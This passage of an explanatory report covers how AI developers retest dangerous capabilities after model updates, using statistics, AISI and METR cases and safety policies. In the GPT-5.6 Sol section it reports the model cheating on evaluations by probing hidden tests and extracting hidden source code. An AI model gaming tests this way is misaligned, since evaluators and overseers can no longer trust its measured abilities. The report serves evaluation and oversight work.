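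Five runs of the same 200 tasks are not equivalent to 1,000 independent results, because repeating those tasks doesn't show how a version would do on others. Results within a single run also aren't independent if many tasks are variations on one exercise, since a version that learns one trick may solve a dozen of them. The calculations above treat all 200 tasks as independent, so the true intervals would be wider if the tasks were closely related. METR suggests giving less weight to additional tasks from the same family.

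### When "no significant difference" is not "no change"

A developer with p ≈ 0.065 could report that the update caused no significant change. Many readers would take this to mean that the update changed nothing, although the data are compatible with a rise of 12 points. A small enough test will almost never show a significant difference, so accepting such a result as evidence of no change would reward developers for testing less.

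Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. For a dangerous ability, "worse" means a higher score. The evaluator first chooses the largest rise that would be acceptable, call it m, and assumes that the true rise is at least that large. Only good evidence can overturn the assumption. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, v2 passes at the 5% level when:

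d + 1.645 × SE < m

For paired results, with b tasks solved only by v2, c only by v1, and n tasks in all:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the team chose a margin of 5 points. Under the new methods, b is 24 and c is 12, so SE is about 3.0 points. The upper limit is 6 + 1.645 × 3.0 ≈ 10.9 points, so v2 fails because this is well above the margin.

The team would have reached a different conclusion with the old methods, under which v2 solved 28 tasks and v1 solved 30. If v2 alone solved 10 and v1 alone solved 12, the SE is about 2.3 points and the upper limit is 2.9 points, well inside the margin. The statistics would be sound, but they would show only that v2 was not much better when the team used methods designed for v1, because a statistical test cannot correct for weak elicitation.

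If the two versions were truly equal but got different results on about 18% of tasks, as they did here, the team would need roughly 450 tasks for an 80% chance of passing this kind of test. The team also has to base the margin on the threat model. The margin should be smaller than the gap between v1's upper limit and the threshold, which was 4.4 points in the old safety case and is now gone. If each version only has to stay within 5 points of the one before it, five updates could add nearly 25 points. The team should therefore compare each new version with the last one it elicited in full.

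If v2's own elicited score is available, it is simpler to test that score directly against the threshold. A non-inferiority test is more useful for supporting a narrower claim, such as that an update did not noticeably raise performance under a given method.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on *The Last Ones*, its simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April) reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) reports 6 of 10 for the newer one.

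The completion rate doubled, but each checkpoint had only ten attempts. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts from separate runs, chance alone would divide nine successes between two groups of ten at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

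The test also assumes that only the model changed. Each post describes ten attempts and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, but neither states whether the prompts and scaffold were identical, so part of any improvement could have come from the setup. The number of steps completed would be a more sensitive measure than the number of finished attacks, so comparing all 20 attempts by steps might be more conclusive. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

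AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed *Cooling Tower*, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before. The April post reports only that the first checkpoint could not complete it. If that checkpoint also had ten attempts, the difference gives p ≈ 0.21. Both results favor the newer checkpoint, but neither is conclusive by itself.

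If a developer had claimed that Mythos Preview could not complete the *Cooling Tower* attack, one verified success by the newer checkpoint would still have refuted the claim for that version in May, whether the p-value was 0.21 or 0.02. AISI had warned against such a claim in April. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office network, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

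Both checkpoints had the same public name, which caused confusion. The research group Epoch AI notes that some people doubted whether Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that some of the benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. McFadyen and colleagues later used the newer checkpoint, whose score on *The Last Ones* leveled off before the token limit. The early checkpoint's score was still rising at the limit, so a reader who knew only the name might think the two results contradict each other.

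AISI concluded more generally that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do, even without a new release.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Two versions can be hard to compare, even when they are tested with identical tasks, budgets and methods, if one of them cheats more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

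GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in its standard agent scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used an intermediate submission to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

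| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

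When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as a success may overstate its ability and counting it as a failure may understate it. Leaving such runs out removed all the data here on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Scoring is harder still when the claim is about hacking, because extracting hidden source code is itself a relevant skill.

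The scoring rule can distort a comparison of versions if it affects one version much more than the other. In the 200-task example, suppose that v1 had cheated on 12 of the 160 tasks that it failed under the new methods, and v2 on none. v1 scores 20% and v2 scores 26% if cheating counts as failure, but both score 26% if it counts as success.

The team should therefore fix one rule before the final test, apply it to both versions, and report how much the result would change under the other rules. If the answer depends on the rule, the team should repair the tasks and run both versions again. Clearer instructions may also help, because METR believes that prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats. Until then, a claim that a model is unable to do something needs to hold under the rule least favorable to that claim. For example, a time horizon of 11.3 hours can't support a claim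 that a model is unable to complete week-long tasks if the same runs could give 270 hours under another rule.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI, the model's developer, had measured and supplied those scores.

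## Deciding when to repeat elicitation and what to claim afterwards

An elicited score describes one version, tested with the methods that evaluators had at the time. It can stop being good evidence if the developer trains the model further or changes who can use it, or if someone outside the company publishes a better scaffold. A developer that relies on the score should decide in advance which of these events require a new test and how much of the earlier work to repeat.

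### What each kind of change does to the old evidence

The table assumes that the old inability claim rested on thorough elicitation of v1, including a helpful-only variant. The minimum re-tests are again judgments.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Default scores | Repeat the default tests, confirm that the weights are the same, and rerun a few old tasks with the best old procedure |
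| Light fine-tuning on tone, format or refusals | Default scores and refusal rates; the elicited score becomes provisional | Make a new helpful-only variant and test it with the best old procedure and one newly adapted setup |
| Large reinforcement-learning run | All default and elicited scores | Full elicitation |
| New tools or more computation per answer | Elicited scores from tests with weaker tools or smaller budgets | Adapt the scaffold to the new tools and raise the budget until the score levels off |
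| Removed safeguards | Any argument that the safeguards prevent harm; also the elicited score, if refusals held it down | Test a helpful-only variant if the old evaluation did not, and reassess the remaining safeguards |
| Released weights | Every claim that assumed limited access | Before release, fine-tune the model as a skilled adversary would, with reinforcement learning on the dangerous task |
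| Better public scaffold, same model | Elicited scores of every version that people can still use | Adapt the scaffold to the version closest to the danger threshold and test it on unseen tasks |

A new system prompt seldom affects the elicited score, because evaluators normally replace the developer's prompt with their own. Similarly, if evaluators tested v1 with 50 million tokens per task and the product's limit then rises from 1 million to 5 million, their result still covers the new limit, though it would not cover a rise to 100 million.

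Removing a safeguard doesn't make the model more capable, so a claim that already held without safeguards still holds, though the rest of the safety case may not.

A better public scaffold is the easiest event to miss, because nothing in the developer's release process draws attention to it. Testing the version closest to the threshold first saves work, but a low result for that version does not fully establish that the weaker ones are below the threshold, since the same scaffold can help one model much more than another. Most releases combine several changes, in which case the strictest row that applies should set the minimum.

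### What the rules require

Three developers' policies and two sets of public rules are relevant to updated models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

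In the European Union, companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their legal duties (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). California's law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

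| Rules | What calls for a new assessment or report | Regular checks or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release of a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has publicly analyzed | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | Findings with each frontier model release |
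| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Lighter checks on various checkpoints after further training |
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to believe that the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | An updated report at least every six months on a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
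| SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | A public report with each such release |

Of the five, the EU Code most directly covers the case where a better scaffold becomes public but the model hasn't changed. Its grounds for updating a report include better evaluation methods and developments that make earlier results unreliable, as well as further training, new tools and more computation.

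Anthropic once ran preliminary checks on both new and existing models, under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model received a full assessment if its performance had risen as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would raise it, or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better measure of progress in elicitation.

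That trigger no longer applies and appears in version 3.4 only in the changelog. The new Risk Reports partly replace it, since each one covers every publicly released model and includes evidence about the models' capabilities. But Anthropic can meet this requirement with old test results, and it expects to analyze similar models together. A Risk Report therefore guarantees that someone reviews an old model again, but it does not require new elicitation.

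Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, or after a sixfold increase in effective computation. Version 3.1 of the framework sets no such interval and requires a full assessment of a later model version only if that model is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case for accepting its risks.

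To decide when to repeat elicitation, Google DeepMind looks at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and "may also" run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. General benchmarks have the advantage that models rarely score zero on them, so an improvement can show. But they could miss the effect of a training run that mostly improved a narrow skill such as hacking. Requiring the light dangerous-capability tests after every large training run would solve much of this problem.

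SB 53 leaves more of the decision to the developer. It does not set a numerical threshold for "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a new report.

### The version used for comparison

Because small updates can add up, it matters which earlier version a company compares the new one with. Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic did under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Small gains since that assessment then accumulate until they trigger a new one.

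Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is weaker on this point. Under it, Anthropic compares a new model with all models whose risks it has publicly analyzed, including in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a release. If every system card contains some risk analysis, each release becomes the baseline for the next, and no single release might ever count as "significantly more capable". The Risk Reports limit this drift to a few months at a time, if Anthropic bases them on fresh tests.

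The EU Code has a separate rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed in full. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no other known difference that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip some duties, including independent outside evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and report.

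*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. This makes sense for a smaller model, but most updates are meant to improve a model, so they should seldom qualify for the same treatment. An update could wrongly qualify if the light benchmarks are so hard that both versions score near zero.

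### How thorough the new test has to be

A rule about when to repeat elicitation achieves little if a company can satisfy it with a few ordinary prompts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was fairly demanding. It required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They tested models without harmlessness training and, at a minimum, fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

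Version 3.4 has no equivalent passage. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, and says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This lets Anthropic adopt better methods, but an outsider can no longer check a particular test against a stated minimum.

The EU Code now has the most specific standard of the five. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely misusers as well as the expected use. It allows simpler methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk.

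Google DeepMind says it seeks to apply appropriate scaffolding and computation. It makes an exception for automating AI research, where it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work. Unlike with misuse, it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into this than it does.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. To claim that a model can't do something, a company that accepts this needs something besides the score, such as a margin for capabilities it has not yet found.

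### How Anthropic's practice compared with its rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls, which it lists in a public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

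A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team gave a different account in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writing that "there was significant under-elicitation but the distance to the thresholds was large". By both accounts, the models were probably below the thresholds, but in the second, this conclusion depends on the large distance because the elicitation was poor.

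Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of testing well. This is a drawback of calendar rules, but it is a better argument for a longer interval, or for lighter tests in between, than for no interval.

For at least one ability, that distance later shrank. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to supplement such judgments with a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

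Outsiders can see some of the elicitation methods that developers use. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' models in November 2025 and recorded, for example, flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per question in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such details help a reader judge how good a new result is. To judge an incremental update, the reader also needs to know which tests the developer reran, which variant of the new version it tested, and which results it carried over from the old version. A system card could give this information in a short table with three columns.

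### Safety margins and why they age

A safety margin is the distance a developer leaves between the measured score and the danger threshold. Part of it covers elicitation that was already possible but that the evaluators didn't do, and part covers methods that don't exist yet. The EU Code of Practice asks companies to allow for both under-elicitation and later improvements in capability. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic included headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after the test, but warned that these effects are very hard to estimate.

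Anthropic's original policy specified a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The 2024 review found that the evaluations in one field were not designed to establish this buffer, and that current techniques could not predict it confidently. The next version of the policy required informal forecasts instead.

Google DeepMind builds its margin into "alert thresholds", which it sets somewhat below each critical level. An alert should come early enough that a model does not reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind judges it still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. New evidence could justify the change, but a developer that moves the threshold after every alert no longer has a margin, so it should publish the reason each time.

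The margin ages because the measured score stays fixed while the public's methods improve. Let T be the danger threshold, U the upper confidence limit on the elicited score, h an allowance for known elicitation that the team did not try, and r the expected monthly gain from new methods. The claim can then stand for about:

t = (T − U − h) / r months

In a hypothetical test, v2 solves 29 of 240 unseen tasks, or 12.1%, with a 95% upper limit of 16.8%. If the threshold is 30%, the allowance is 4 points and new methods add 1.5 points a month, the upper limit plus the allowance would reach the threshold in t = (30 − 16.8 − 4) / 1.5 ≈ 6.1 months.

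The developer has to estimate r. The best way is to keep an old version and test it periodically with the latest methods. Because the model stays the same, any lasting rise in its score comes from elicitation. Falling token prices also contribute to r. In AISI's example, a model gained 5.4 points each time its token budget doubled, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money would gain 5.4 points whenever the price of tokens halved.

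Elicitation can also improve in jumps. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in two harnesses differed by 37 points on the same day, much more than the margin in this example. An expiry date that assumes steady progress therefore has to come with a list of events that end the claim early.

### Writing a claim that can expire

A typical inability claim might read: "The model cannot help an amateur break into a power company's network." It doesn't identify the version, and nobody could tell when to withdraw it. Using the same hypothetical test, the developer could write:

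> Version v2, with the weights and settings recorded on September 14, 2026, solves fewer than 30% of network intrusion tasks like those in our test when a person with technical skills but no security training uses it through the API. Testers spent 900 hours and $400,000 on elicitation. They used a helpful-only variant, two adapted scaffolds, fine-tuning on 200 expert solutions, and up to 50 million tokens and five checked attempts per task. The variant solved 29 of 240 unseen tasks (95% upper limit: 16.8%). This claim expires on March 14, 2027, or earlier if we train the weights further, release them, offer fine-tuning or exceed the tested token limit, or if a public method raises the score on our practice tasks by more than 4 points.

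With the version, methods, budget and threat model, another team can repeat the test or look for something it left out. The claim covers only that threat model, so it gives no assurance about a professional hacker with stolen weights. The expiry date is counted from the end of elicitation, even if the developer takes two months to publish, because the methods start to become outdated then.

The last condition works only if someone checks it, so a developer could assign one person to try new public scaffolds on the practice tasks every month. The EU Code supports this kind of wording because it calls for companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

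To renew the claim, the team repeats the elicitation with current methods and calculates a new expiry date. Suppose the upper limit has risen to 22% by March. With the same allowance and rate, the new claim lasts (30 − 22 − 4) / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 months. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment and the resulting decision within about a month. If a claim would expire in about the time the team needs to retest the model, the developer should stop relying on it and prepare a different argument.

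This scheme doesn't work for released weights, because the developer can't recall them when the claim expires. The margin would have to last as long as people might use the weights, which is much harder to justify than six months. Anthropic's version 2.2 noted that safeguards may also be difficult or impossible to defend in testing once weights are public, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily.

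### What replaces a failed claim

A claim can fail without proof that the model is dangerous. For example, better methods left the evidence for both versions too weak to support a 25% limit. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it, strengthen the safeguards, and test whether the model might also have reached the next threshold.

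As a result, the inability claim shifts to a higher level of capability. A developer might no longer be able to claim that v2 can't help an amateur attack a company network, but still have good evidence that v2 can't help a skilled team attack industrial control systems. For the lower level, the developer needs to argue that safeguards prevent the harm and support this with separate evidence, such as attempts by skilled testers to get past the filters. If the worry is that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, the argument could instead rely on monitoring and on evidence about how the model behaves. Anthropic's sabotage reports go some way towards making this kind of argument.

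Stronger safeguards take time to build and test. In the meantime, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to block certain responses or send some requests to a less capable model. If these measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model.

Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. If equally capable models are available with few safeguards, releasing one more may add little risk. Developers should present this as an argument about added risk, not as a claim that their model lacks the capability. They also need to recheck the argument over time, because the other models may gain safeguards or become unavailable.

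### The cost of testing every update

Fully eliciting every update would be very expensive. A developer that made 20 updates a year and used METR's month-long protocol would need 20 team-months and, at $2 million per update, $40 million. Tired teams working to constant deadlines might also produce worse tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval.

Developers and evaluators have mostly answered this objection with tiers of testing. OpenAI's framework combines cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent "Deep Dives", according to AI Lab Watch. An example framework from METR (2025) likewise sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations during both development and deployment. For inability claims, three tiers would cover the changes in the first table:

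| Tier | When to use it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Record check | The weights are the same, and the old test already covered the new tools, limits and access | Verify the weights and rerun about 20 old tasks with the best old procedure |
| Light test | A short training run on tone, format or refusals, or a new public scaffold | Run the best old procedure and one newly adapted setup on about 100 tasks of varied difficulty, using a helpful-only variant |
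| Full elicitation | A large training run, a release of weights, an expired claim, or a light test that cannot rule out a meaningful rise | Repeat the whole procedure, from practice tasks to final test |

At AISI's average of $10 per cyber run, a light test that runs 100 tasks five times in each of two setups would cost about $10,000 in computation. If 18 of the 20 updates need only the light test, the developer spends $180,000 on those and $4 million on full elicitation for the other two. The total is roughly a tenth of the cost of full elicitation for all 20. Staff time for the light tests would add to this, but the saving would still be large.

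The saving is worthwhile only if the light test detects most real increases. Suppose 5% of the 18 small updates each year, or about 0.9, raise elicitable capability by an amount that matters. In the earlier Bayesian example, default answers revealed one increase in five. At that rate, the developer would miss 0.72 increases a year, or about one every 17 months. With a light test that caught 80%, the developer would miss 0.18 a year, or about one every five and a half years.

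A developer can estimate how sensitive its light test is by running the test alongside full elicitation for a while, or by applying it to pairs of old versions whose elicited scores are already known. A perfect record is convincing only if it covers many cases. If the test catches all of 10 known increases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05.

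An update also has to qualify for the lighter tier: the developer should have a complete record of what changed, including the training data and the number of training steps, and the claim it wants to keep should not have expired. The light test should then show that any rise since the last version that had full elicitation is smaller than the remaining margin.

The developer benefits from calling an update small, so it should choose the tier before seeing any scores, and someone outside the product team should approve the choice. If the record is incomplete, for instance because an outside evaluator knows only that the model "has been improved", the updated model should undergo full elicitation.
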